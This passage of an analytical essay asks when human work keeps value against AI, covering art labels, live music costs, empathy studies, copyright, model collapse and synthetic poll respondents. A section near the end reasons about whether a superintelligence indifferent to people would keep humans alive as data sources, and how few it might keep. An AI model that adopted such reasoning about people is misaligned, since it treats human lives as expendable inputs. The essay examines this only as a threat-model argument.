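Experiments with labels have the same limitation. They keep the work the same and change what people believe about it, so they can show that the belief affects the rating. But the experimenter can create that belief without a human artist. In a 2023 study by Bellaiche and colleagues, people preferred the pictures labeled as human-made, although an AI had made every picture, as The Decoder's *People like human art more than AI art, but it's complicated* points out. The preference therefore came entirely from the label. The study shows that people value human authorship when they believe in it, but not that the human is irreplaceable.

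Outside the laboratory, people often assume that a human made an AI-generated picture without being told so. *Beauty Is Human* finds that people who love such a picture tend to think a human made it. They may love it because they believe this, or they may assume that only a human could make something so good. In either case, a seller who doesn't say how the picture was made could collect some of the premium for human work without lying.

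The preference for human work can still be reasonable and real. A man who buys a forged painting has been cheated even if he never finds out, and the forger could cheat him only because real paintings by the artist exist. But the preference will support artists only as long as buyers can trust the labels.

Suppose buyers will pay $30 for a print they know to be human-made and $20 for an equally attractive AI print. If they believe that a share q of the prints labelled "human-made" really are, they will pay about 20 + 10q dollars for one, or $26 at q = 0.6. If a human-made print costs $8 more to make, an honest artist earns less than an honest seller of AI prints unless q is above 0.8. Artists who can't make a living will leave the market, which lowers the share of true labels and reduces the price further. A certificate that buyers trusted completely would restore the $30 price, but it would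 have to cost less than $2 per print for the artist to earn more than the AI seller. Imas lists "provenance certifiers" among the jobs he expects to emerge.

How much an artist gains from an honest label depends on how specific the buyer's goal is. Someone who wants a print by any human can choose among millions of people who paint, and competition between them may keep their pay low. Someone who wants a work by Anadol won't accept an unsigned machine-made picture or a better one by an unknown painter.

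## Live performance and sympathy: when the person is part of the service

People at a concert have come to hear musicians play, whereas people who buy a game may never think about its designer. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained how this affects costs in their 1966 book *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma*. They wanted to know why American orchestras, theatres and dance companies were always short of money while the country grew richer. In one of their examples, four musicians play a 45-minute Schubert string quartet, which takes three hours of combined work, the same as it would have in the 1820s.

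A factory that halves the labour in each lamp becomes more efficient, because its customers want lamps and don't care how long they took to make. A quartet that played at double speed would spoil the piece. The audience pays for the playing itself, so the musicians can't cut their labour without giving the audience less of what it paid for.

### Why live music becomes relatively expensive

Suppose factory workers and musicians both earn $20 an hour, and each factory worker makes one lamp an hour. Better machines then double the factory's output per hour, and factory wages double too. Musicians' pay has to keep up, or musically talented young people would take factory jobs instead. Leaving out materials, rehearsals and the hall, the costs change as follows.

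| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $20 | $40 |
| Labour cost of a lamp | $20 (1 hour) | $20 (half an hour) |
| Labour cost of a performance | $60 (3 hours) | $120 (3 hours) |
| Lamps that cost as much as one performance | 3 | 6 |

If productivity in the rest of the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, the relative cost of a performance doubles about every 35 years, even though the musicians are as good as ever. Economists call this the cost disease.

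The name "cost disease" makes the effect sound worse than it is. A performance costs three hours' wages in both columns, so a worker can afford as many concerts as before and twice as many lamps. But the example assumes that factories still need workers and have to pay them more. If AI ran the factories alone, former lamp makers would be looking for other jobs, some of them as musicians, and musicians' wages could fall very low even though the quartet would still need four players.

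The number of listeners can also change. Three hours of playing comes to 54 seconds of labour per listener in a hall with 200 seats and about 5 seconds in one with 2,000. A recording spreads the same three hours over millions of people.

### What recordings replaced

In the 1920s many American musicians made their living by accompanying silent films. After soundtracks replaced them, their union, the American Federation of Musicians, counted about 22,000 theatre jobs lost within three years and only a few hundred created by the soundtracks. Cinema audiences came for a film with music, and few seem to have minded where the music came from. But people kept going to concerts, although they could soon hear the same pieces at home for much less money.

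People may switch to recordings because of the price, so switching doesn't prove that they had an output-only goal. Imagine 100 people who enjoy quartets. A recording costs almost nothing and a concert ticket costs $40. Thirty of them care only about the sound, 55 would pay up to $15 extra to hear it live, and 15 would pay up to $60 extra. At $40, only the last 15 go to the concert. The other 85 choose the recording, even though 55 of them prefer live musicians. If tickets fell to $10, 70 people would go.

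The share of listeners who switched to recordings is an upper limit on the share who wanted only the sound. Some listening to recordings didn't replace a live performer, since very few people ever hired musicians to play at breakfast. Recordings also preserve part of the human role. Someone who plays a Maria Callas record gives up being in the room with her but still hears her sing.

Some people still buy concert tickets for reasons other than seeing the stars in person. At ABBA Voyage, which opened in London in 2022, a paying crowd watches digital likenesses of the four singers, accompanied by a live band. People evidently value loud music, dancing and a night out with friends a good deal, even when the stars are absent.

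### Sympathy with a human or an AI label

Sympathy looks like a harder case for machines than music, since people often want another person's concern. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in nine studies with 6,282 participants, reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. In the basic version, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed that another participant was writing theirs, while others believed that an AI was.

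People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. In the first study, the label shifted ratings by 0.34 standard deviations, according to *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a student project that repeated the experiment with 272 people and found a shift of 0.47. An effect of 0.34 is modest. If we compare a random person from each group, the one who believed a human wrote the replies gives the higher rating about 60 per cent of the time.

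*It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary from a co-author's institute, the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the label made almost no difference when the reply only showed understanding of what the person felt, but mattered when the reply claimed to share the feeling or to care. People seem willing to believe that a machine understands their problem, but not that it cares.

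Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate AI reply and a slower human one, and many chose to wait. Some chose to wait even when the human would only read their story and send nothing back. A silent reader produces no text that a machine could improve on, so these participants must have wanted a person to know what had happened to them. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that some were willing to wait up to two years. Agreeing to a two-year wait is much easier than sitting through one, so the figure is better evidence of how strongly they felt than of what they would do.

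As with pictures, though, a false label can make people feel comforted without a person's involvement, since a machine wrote every reply labeled "human" that comforted them.

### When people prefer the machine's reply

People usually rate AI replies above human ones when they don't know which is which. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an earlier study in which medical professionals compared unlabelled answers from doctors and AI to patients' questions. They preferred the AI's answers in 78.6 per cent of 585 cases and also found them more empathic. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), evaluators rated AI replies as more compassionate than even those of trained crisis responders.

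People can still rate AI responses above human ones when the responses are correctly labelled. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked 641 people to rate advice for a friend facing a break-up from 1 to 5. Their average ratings for overall quality were as follows.

| Who wrote the advice | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
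| A person | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| An AI | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

The AI label lowered ratings slightly, but not statistically significantly, and correctly labelled AI advice (3.91) still scored higher than correctly labelled human advice (3.64). This conflicts less with Rubin and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because Festor and colleagues asked bystanders about advice, whereas Rubin and colleagues asked people about replies to their own troubles. Advice is also closer to an output-only good, since it can be useful whether or not its author cares.

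Wenger and colleagues studied whether people choose human or AI replies when the labels are true. In three of their four studies, participants imagined a series of mostly painful situations and, for each one, picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". In the fourth, they described events from their own lives. They chose the human option 57 to 62 per cent of the time but rated the AI's replies higher. The AI led by more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when student research assistants wrote the human replies, but by only about 0.2 when the human replies came from a set selected for quality. Much of the AI's advantage was therefore over people who weren't especially good at writing condolences.

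A common explanation for the preference for humans is that giving attention takes them effort. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* makes this point about a friend who sits through a difficult conversation. Wenger and colleagues found that people valued replies more when they thought more effort had gone into them, but also thought the AI had made more effort than the humans had. Perhaps they were judging effort by how long and careful the text was, and a machine can produce long, careful text with almost no effort.

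These ratings have a weakness, because people rated an AI reply only after choosing the AI. To avoid this problem, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people which partner they wanted and then randomly assigned them a stranger or an AI for a five-minute text conversation. Participants knew which they were talking to. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But people who talked to the AI became more willing to choose it, including those who had wanted a human. In a separate 28-day study with 981 people, daily conversations with an AI also shifted preferences away from humans, though only when the conversations turned personal. A preference for human sympathy may therefore weaken as people talk to an AI, even if they initially wanted a human.

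Some people have a reason to avoid humans altogether. Participants in these experiments expected a human to be more supportive than an AI but also more judgemental, and the difference in expected judgement was larger. A man who is ashamed of his gambling debts may not want to tell a human, because a human could think less of him.

In a February survey for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 10 per cent of American adults, or about a fifth of chatbot users, reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice. Only 4 per cent used them for companionship. The Association for Psychological Science uses a broader measure and puts the share who have ever used AI for emotional support or mental health advice at nearly a quarter. But in Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), 39 per cent thought chatbots did more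 to hurt lonely people who used them, while 19 per cent thought they did more to help. Adults under 30 use chatbots for support more than older adults do, yet 49 per cent of them thought chatbots did more to hurt.

It also doesn't show that a machine replaced somebody. A woman who types out her worries to a chatbot at 2 a.m. may have nobody else to talk to at that hour. Some of this sympathy, like music at breakfast, adds to what people provided before, though some may replace sympathy from a friend, as the 28-day study suggests.

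### Presence, origin and accountability

McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, propose a test for when human work keeps a higher price than AI's. They ask whether a person's judgement, attention, authorship or responsibility is part of what the customer is buying, or only incidental to the result. People who use AI in their work can still pass the test. For example, a therapist who lets software write up her notes is still selling her attention. McGurk and Khachaturov distinguish three kinds of work that can pass.

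| Kind of work | What the customer is buying | Example | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational presence | Attention from a person who chooses to give it | Therapy | Exhaustion of the workers |
| Aesthetic provenance | An object with a human origin | Handmade pottery | Convincing imitations |
| Accountability | Someone who answers for a judgement | Medicine, law | A change in regulation |

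Their case for presence is weaker than for the other two, as they partly concede. They accept that people form emotional bonds with chatbots and that customers looking for company may settle for one. They expect presence to matter more in professional care, where the client relies on a practitioner's moral and professional responsibility. That is plausible, but the experiments on sympathy can't confirm it because they used brief exchanges between strangers.

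McGurk and Khachaturov also doubt that the extra money customers pay for human presence would reach the people who provide it. Women, migrants and people on low incomes do much of the world's care work. An agency could charge a family more for a human carer and pay her the same as before. Because mainly rich customers would pay the premium, it might support few livelihoods, which is also a problem for Imas's forecast of a growing relational sector.

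Accountability needs someone who can lose a licence, pay damages or go to prison, but that person doesn't have to do most of the work. A doctor who used to write 20 reports a day might sign 200 that an AI had drafted. The hospital would need a tenth as many doctors for that task, each answering for ten times as many mistakes. A company may even be able to take the professional's place. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect firms to compete on their ability to insure the results of AI work. A patient whose only concern is compensation if something goes wrong may be as happy with an insurer as with a doctor.

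### A human author under American copyright law

The law recognizes some acts only if a person performs them. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested one of these rules with a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He applied to register its copyright in 2018 and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the author. The US Copyright Office refused. Thaler sued the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, and lost in a district court in 2023 and in a federal appeals court in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2026, so the appeals court's decision stands.

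The appeals court reasoned that the Copyright Act of 1976 treats authors as human beings throughout, and the quality of the picture played no part in its decision. The act normally makes the author the first owner of the copyright, and a machine can't own property. The copyright's term usually depends on the length of the author's life, and the act provides for the author's surviving spouse and children. People who use AI can still be authors if they contribute enough themselves. In January 2025, the Copyright Office published its view that writing prompts generally isn't enough.

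Authorship mostly gives people rights, while a doctor's accountability imposes duties, but both depend on a rule about who can hold a legal position. Such a rule can create work for people even when customers don't care who does it. Suppose a studio needs a cartoon character for a game. An illustrator costs $4,000 more than an image generator, but her drawing comes with a copyright, and the right to stop rivals from copying the character is worth $10,000. The studio therefore hires the illustrator, even though players would be equally happy with either version.

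If Congress extended copyright to machine-made pictures, the studio would get protection worth $10,000 whether it used the illustrator or the generator, and using the generator would save it the $4,000. The illustrator would lose the job even though her skill, the generator and the players' tastes had not changed. The appeals court based its decision on the statute and left open whether the Constitution also requires a human author, so an ordinary act of Congress might be enough. In 1988 the British Parliament gave copyright to computer-generated works with no human author and treated whoever arranged for their creation as the author. In 2024 the British government consulted on abolishing that protection.

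McGurk and Khachaturov likewise argue that, for accountability in general, this work is protected by law rather than by economics. Repealing that protection may still be a loss if the rule served a goal of its own. Many defendants would object to a verdict from software, even an accurate one, because they want other citizens to judge them. By contrast, the players in the example lose nothing when the studio drops its illustrator.

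### Needing a person and preferring one

A man wants his sister to sing at his wedding, but she lives in Australia and he can't afford her flight, so he plays a song from a streaming service instead. A café owner likes having a pianist in the evenings but switches to a playlist to save $200 a night. Both men replaced a musician with a recording because of the price, but only the café owner still got what he wanted, which was pleasant music for his customers.

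At a single price, the café owner and the groom appear to make the same choice, but they would respond differently if the machine improved. A better playlist would make the café owner less likely to bring the pianist back. The groom would still send for his sister if flights became cheap, however good streaming got, because his goal requires her, while the café owner only prefers a pianist if the price is low enough.

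By this standard, most people's wish for sympathy from a human stranger looks like a preference rather than a requirement. Someone who required a human would have chosen the human reply every time, but participants in the experiments by Wenger and colleagues typically chose the AI for about four replies in ten. People who would wait for a human just to read their story come closer to requiring one, because a better AI reply would not give them a human reader.

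Sympathy from a friend builds a relationship that people can turn to later, the psychologist Desmond Ong, one of Rubin's co-authors, told the Association for Psychological Science. After a funeral, a chatbot may write a kinder message than an old friend does, but it won't come by with a meal later that week. Few people are paid for this kind of sympathy, though, so the need for a friend to provide it protects few jobs.

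## Training data: when models need text written by people

A language model learns by predicting text. Until a few years ago, people had written nearly all the text that developers used for this, but models now write a growing share. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers prompt models to produce instructions, dialogues, worked reasoning and sometimes entire collections of training text for the next models. A model writes a page more cheaply than a person does, which is one reason to think AI might replace people even as a source of data.

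The best-known objection is model collapse, in which models get worse as each is trained on the output of the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought it to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), which reports that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on text from the first, and so on. The ninth-generation model, given the start of a passage about medieval architecture, produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

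*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) describes two stages. In the first, rare patterns appear too rarely in the model's output, although average performance looks stable. In the second, the output becomes less varied overall, factual accuracy falls, and the model may produce nonsense. Developers could easily miss the first stage because a test of common questions won't reveal it.

### How repeated fitting loses variety

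The mathematics is easier to follow with numbers than with text. Suppose a model describes people's heights with a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Each round has three steps.

1. Draw n heights at random from the current curve.
2. Fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make this sample most probable. The new mean is the sample's average, and the new variance is the average squared distance from it.
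3. Throw the sample away and start again from the new curve.

Step 2 underestimates the spread a little. If the current variance is σ², squared distances from the current curve's own mean average σ². But the fit measures distances from the sample's average, which lies closer to the sample. That average misses the curve's mean by a squared distance of σ²/n on average, so

expected new variance = σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (1 − 1/n).

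With n = 100, each round keeps 99 per cent of the expected variance, so about 37 per cent (0.99^100) is left after 100 rounds. Most runs end with less than this, because a few runs with a large variance pull up the average. The median run ends with about 13 per cent.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would remove the bias, but the curve would still collapse. For example, if each round multiplied the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chances, the average factor would be 1, but one round of each would leave only 75 per cent of the original variance. Over many rounds, the variance would shrink towards zero in nearly every run, while a very few runs with enormous variance would keep the average at its starting value. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance of a repeatedly refitted Gaussian goes to zero with probability 1, provided each round uses the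 same number of samples and that number is at least three.

Rare words disappear from text in a similar way. If a dialect word makes up one in every 10,000 words and the next model trains on 5,000 words, the word has a 61 per cent chance of being missing from the sample. A simple model that copies the frequencies in its sample will then never produce the word, and neither will its successors.

Larger samples slow this process but don't remove every cause of collapse. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, also list errors from models that can't represent the true distribution and from imperfect training. They also warn about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose people choose the rarer of two ways to phrase a remark 10 per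 cent of the time. At T = 0.5, a perfect model of these people would use it 1.2 per cent of the time. A second model, trained on the first one's output and run at the same temperature, would use it about 0.015 per cent of the time, even with unlimited data.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Step 3 above discards the old sample. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied to Shumailov and colleagues that developers can instead keep their real data and add synthetic data to it. They found that the error then stays within a fixed limit, no matter how many rounds of training follow.

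The mean of the bell curve shows why. Each fit to a new sample of n heights adds a random error to the mean, and if each sample replaces the last, these errors add up. With n = 100, the expected squared error after 100 fits is about 63 times what it was after the first. If the samples accumulate instead, the second is half of the pool, the third is a third of it, and so on. A sample that makes up 1/t of the pool adds only 1/t² as much squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. So the expected squared error stays less than 65 per cent above its value after the first fit, however many fits follow.

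Adding synthetic data to the original real data can prevent model collapse, but it doesn't make the model more accurate. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove that if all new data is synthetic, the expected squared error in the mean stays between one and two times that of the original real sample. For example, someone who measures the heights of 100 people and generates a million more from the fitted curve learns nothing more about how tall people are.

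### How much human data is enough

Most developers collect new text from the web, where human and synthetic writing are mixed. Turgeman and Tirer modelled this with a Gaussian. In their model, each new batch contains some real samples and some from the current model, nobody can tell which are which, and all the data accumulates. They found that any fixed share of real data above zero lets the fitted curve eventually approach the true one. The share can also fall towards zero, as long as it falls slowly enough.

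But "eventually" can be a very long time. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error in the mean falls as fast as it would with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. It falls much more slowly once the synthetic share exceeds half.

| Synthetic share of each new batch | How many times more data it takes to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 90% | 32 |
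| 99% | About 1,000,000,000,000,000 |

In Turgeman and Tirer's simulation, a pool of a million samples, 90 per cent of them synthetic, gave an estimate of the mean about as accurate as 100 real samples would have given. Anyone able to pick out the pool's 100,000 real samples would have had a thousand times as much usable data. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on a mixture of small photographs and its own output. With any share of real photographs, its images stayed better than at the start, but with a large synthetic share they stopped improving at some point, which the theory doesn't predict.

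Whether 90 per cent synthetic data causes "collapse" depends on the definition. Turgeman and Tirer say it doesn't, because the error still goes to zero. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, define collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition the same process does collapse, because the gap between the two models keeps widening. Such differences help explain why Xie and Hu can write that even a small proportion of synthetic data may cause collapse.

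In September 2026 a further result appeared to require far more human data. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, consider a model that chooses among n possible outcomes, such as the words in a vocabulary. Write θ for the model's probabilities, τ(θ) for the same probabilities after the temperature setting has changed them, θ₀ for the probabilities in human data, and μ for the number of human items added per synthetic item. Over many rounds of accumulating data,

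rate of change of θ = (τ(θ) − θ) + μ × (θ₀ − θ) + training error.

The first term moves the model towards its own distorted output, and the second moves it towards the human data. Marchi and colleagues prove that the model settles near a stable distribution if μ is above a threshold. They assume that the training error is bounded, that such a distribution exists, and that every outcome has some chance of appearing in human data. Their threshold is always greater than

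2 ÷ (T × δ × m),

where δ is the smallest probability in the human data and m is the smallest in the stable distribution. Since n probabilities add up to 1, neither δ nor m can be larger than 1/n, so the threshold is greater than 2n²/T. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words at T = 1, that comes to more than 5 billion human words for every synthetic one.

No developer could meet that condition, but the theorem shows only that this much human data is enough, and less might also work. At T = 1, τ(θ) equals θ and the first term vanishes, so without training error any μ above zero brings the model back to the human distribution.

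Lower temperatures do create a real minimum for the amount of human text. Suppose people write "colour" and "color" equally often, and a model generates text at T = 0.5. According to the equation, a small lead for one spelling disappears if there is more human text than synthetic text, and grows if there is less. With half as much human text as synthetic, the model settles at about 79 per cent for one spelling, although people are evenly divided. The true minimum here is therefore one human item per synthetic item, whereas the theorem requires more than 16.

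In both results, the "real" or "human" data need not come from living people. Marchi and colleagues define human data in a footnote as any data from a fixed external distribution. A library of old books, sampled repeatedly, would fit that definition if it contained every outcome in question.

Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about groups of models that learn from one another. In their analysis, a model avoids collapse if everything it learns from can be traced back to a stable source, which can be natural data or a model that developers have stopped updating. Models that learn from a frozen model may inherit its mistakes, but they don't keep adding to them without limit. A model can also learn entirely from a second model, provided the second learns from natural data. But if a model learns from one trained solely on its own output, both will collapse, even if the first also has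 a good source.

### Imitating people and solving problems

So far, "error" has meant distance from the original distribution. That is the right measure for a model meant to write as people do, because human text is then the standard of correctness, as human games were for the chess program Maia.

The standard for a model's answers depends on what the model is for. Suppose 70 per cent of a group of children say that 7 × 8 is 56, 20 per cent say 54 and 10 per cent say 48. A model trained on corrected answers gives 56 every time. This is what a shopkeeper needs from a calculator, but it doesn't help a teacher who wants to know what mistakes to expect.

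Many uses of language models combine the two goals. A lawyer who asks for a letter to a client wants it to state the law correctly in a tone that suits a human reader. Statutes and judgments can settle whether the law is right, but the right tone depends on how people respond to letters.

### Training on answers that a program can check

When a computer can check answers, a training set can be more accurate than the model that produced it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the usual process, in which a model generates raw data from a small set of starting examples and developers then filter and score it, with filtering the most important step. If a model solves a certain kind of problem on 10 per cent of its attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5 per cent. A checker can pick out the correct solutions, and the next model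 can train on those alone.

This is consistent with the mathematics of collapse. In the Gaussian example, every new sample came from the fitted curve, so nothing could correct the curve's errors. A checker adds information that the model's output lacks by identifying which answers are right. For mathematics, the checker may be a program such as Lean, which confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. Running tests can check computer code, and building a battery can check its design.

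In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported results for R1-Zero, a model that had already learned from a large body of text. DeepSeek trained it further by rewarding correct answers, without giving it any worked solutions written by people. Rules checked the answers to mathematics problems, and tests checked the code. The model's score on problems from the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. It still depended on people, who had set the problems and written most of the text it started from.

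Selection can help even when the check is less exact than a proof. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that when a regression model learns from a flawed generator, training on a small, well-chosen fraction of the generated examples can remove the part of the error that causes collapse. The selection rule has to be roughly aligned with the truth, so this method also needs some information from outside the generator.

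That information often comes from something other than people. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) discusses digital twins, which are detailed simulations of particular engineered systems. An engineer can generate unlimited data from a digital twin, but she can't tell from the simulation alone whether training on this data will help. She has to test the trained model on measurements from the real equipment.

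Checkers also have limits. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests left out. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is interesting or that its formal statement means what a mathematician intended. For jokes, as for condolence letters, developers still have to rely on human judges or on a model trained to predict their judgments.

### What developers still need from people

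As long as people are the customers, developers need new human data as well as the existing stock. People coin words, change their minds and elect new governments, and an archive from 2026 won't contain the slang of 2030. An unchanging source of data would keep a model from collapsing, but the model would go out of date.

The need for this data doesn't guarantee anyone a living, just as Maia's need for human games didn't. People write hotel complaints and printer advice for their own reasons, and a company that can collect such text for almost nothing has little reason to pay for more of it. But it may pay for text that few people can supply, such as a surgeon's explanation of an unusual operation.

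Buyers also need to know that people produced the data. According to Wu and colleagues, synthetic text has turned up even in annotations that researchers bought from online workers, so researchers who wanted human judgements may have paid for a chatbot's. As with art prints, workers can earn more for human-made data only if buyers can verify its origin. Turgeman and Tirer's simulation suggests that verification could be very valuable when most of the available data is synthetic.

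### Whether an AI would keep people for their data

A more ambitious argument applies to a superintelligence that has no human customers and doesn't care about people. Samuel Butler argued as early as 1863 that machines would need humans in order to reproduce. In later discussions of AI risk, some people have argued that even an AI whose only goal was to get gold atoms would need humans as objects of study. It might one day meet aliens, and human history, which would be irreplaceable once lost, would be among its best clues to how other intelligent species develop.

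A strength of this argument is that it doesn't require the AI to like people, and information about the AI's origins could be useful for many different goals. But to show that the AI would protect the people now alive, the argument has to establish three further claims.

**The AI needs new data.** Libraries, recordings and medical databases already hold a vast amount of information about people, and storing it would take a very small share of the solar system's resources. New data is worth collecting only if it adds something the AI can use. Critics of the argument say a single generation of people would supply more than enough. Its defenders think the subject would take far longer to exhaust, perhaps billions of years.

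Model collapse doesn't show that an AI would need living people, since a fixed archive of human writing can serve as a stable source. The fact that human writing goes out of date doesn't show this either. Developers need to know how people will write in 2030 because people will be using their products then. If there were no people, there would be no new slang missing from the archive. An AI would therefore need some other reason to want living humans before it had a use for up-to-date data about them.

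**The argument assumes that the data has to come from living people.** An AI might instead run simulations based on detailed scans of bodies and brains. Those simulations could be wrong, and *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* gives a reason to keep some real people for comparison, because you can't judge a simulation by its own output. This seems to be the best argument for living subjects. But the paper's purpose is to use as few real tests as possible, and an AI would have the same incentive. Some people would add that a perfect simulation of a person is a person. Even if they are right, the simulation doesn't help the ordinary person it replaced.

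**The AI needs many people.** To estimate the share of humanity that has some habit to within one percentage point, 19 times out of 20, a researcher needs about 9,600 randomly chosen people. That number is almost the same whether the population is 1 million or 8 billion. Making the estimate ten times as precise takes 100 times as many people, so each additional person improves it less than the one before.

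Upkeep doesn't fall in the same way. Suppose the harm from imprecise data is A/n when the AI studies n people, and keeping each person costs it u. The total A/n + u × n is lowest when

n = √(A ÷ u).

An AI that cared 100 times as much about the data would therefore keep only 10 times as many people. It would also compare human data with other sources of the same information. To learn about aliens, it could study other animals, create new forms of life or examine the history of AI systems, which might be more varied than humans.

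Rare traits are the best reason to keep a large population. If a condition affects one person in a million, finding 100 cases takes about 100 million people. Some things exist only on a large scale, such as a world economy or a language with a billion speakers. An AI with a strong enough interest in these things might keep billions of people. But few goals require that interest, and an AI that wanted more cases of a rare condition could breed people who had it.

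## Opinion surveys: replacing respondents with language models

Pollsters need current data from living people, but several companies now sell a substitute in which a language model answers a survey as particular people would, such as a 50-year-old white man from Oregon or a 25-year-old Black woman from Texas. Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026) names the established survey company Qualtrics and a newer firm, Synthetic Users, among the sellers.

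The goal of opinion research requires data from humans, but it has never required data from everyone the research describes. Pollsters already use answers from 1,000 Americans to estimate what more than 250 million others think. A model that predicts people well might let pollsters survey fewer than 1,000.

### From backgrounds to answers

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, called the method "silicon sampling" and tried it with GPT-3. It has three steps.

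1. Take the backgrounds of real people from a nationally representative survey, including their age, race, income and political views.
2. Turn each background into a first-person description and have the model continue it with an answer to the survey question.
3. Average the answers.

Step 1 is necessary because much of the training text comes from the internet, and the people who write there aren't a cross-section of the country. If p(b) is the share of the population with background b, and v(b) is the share of those people who vote Republican, then the national Republican share is the sum of p(b) × v(b) over all backgrounds. The survey supplies p(b), so the model only has to estimate v(b).

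In one test, GPT-3 and real survey respondents each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought a person had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's. But a convincing list may differ from what the respondent would have written. Argyle and colleagues recommended using silicon samples (simulated respondents) to explore hypotheses before a costly study with people. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), posted a month earlier, had proposed a similar method for repeating classic experiments.

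### What an answer costs

A model's answers aren't always much cheaper than people's. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) note that online panels remain relatively inexpensive. When Pew Research Center tested AI respondents, it used only 6,700 of the 8,512 people in one survey because of the cost of running the model (*Methodology*, 2026).

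How much a model saves over human respondents depends largely on the length of the description it reads. Suppose a panel charges $5 for each person who answers 20 questions, or 25 cents an answer, and a model costs $5 per million words of input. With a 500-word description, the model's answer costs a quarter of a cent. With 20,000 words about each person, which the model rereads for every question, it costs 10 cents.

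### How well the answers match

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) describes a test in which Pew Research Center built a "digital twin" of each member of its panel who had taken one of three surveys between January and April 2026. Each twin was Claude Opus 4.6 given the person's demographic details, voting history and answers to 71 earlier questions. Across nearly 300 new questions, the twins' results differed from the human results by an average of 12 percentage points.

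| Question | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Knows which right the First Amendment guarantees | 52% | 98% |
| Thinks China benefits more than the US from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| Hispanic adults at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup | 43% | 97% |
| Thinks abortion should be illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% |
| Approves of Donald Trump's performance, April 2026 | 34% | 46% |

The twins' answers varied too little. Nearly half of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose. The twins also missed a change in opinion. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that Trump's approval fell from 37 to 34 per cent between January and April, while the twins' figure stayed at 46.

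The average error was larger for Black adults (15.1 points) than for white adults (12.5), although part of this gap may come from sampling error in the human surveys. Switching models didn't easily fix the errors, since on a subset of questions GPT-5.1 made the public look more extreme than it is and Opus made it look more moderate.

Pew ran Opus on a low reasoning setting, so a better set-up might have given more accurate results. Pew also notes that asking a model directly for the national percentages is generally more accurate than adding up individual twins' answers. It used twins to see where the errors came from.

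In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether a twin answers like the person it is based on. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

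Peng and colleagues also measured accuracy as 100 per cent minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale. The twins scored 74.8 per cent, twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6 per cent, and random answers scored 62.9 per cent. These baselines matter because earlier studies reported that twins were 85 or 88 per cent as accurate as people repeating their own answers, which makes twins sound close to a replacement for respondents.

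Results from other countries are also mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a comparison of language models with 67,201 people in 74 countries. The models recovered most differences between demographic groups but only about half of the cultural dimensions.

### Testing a questionnaire or learning what people think

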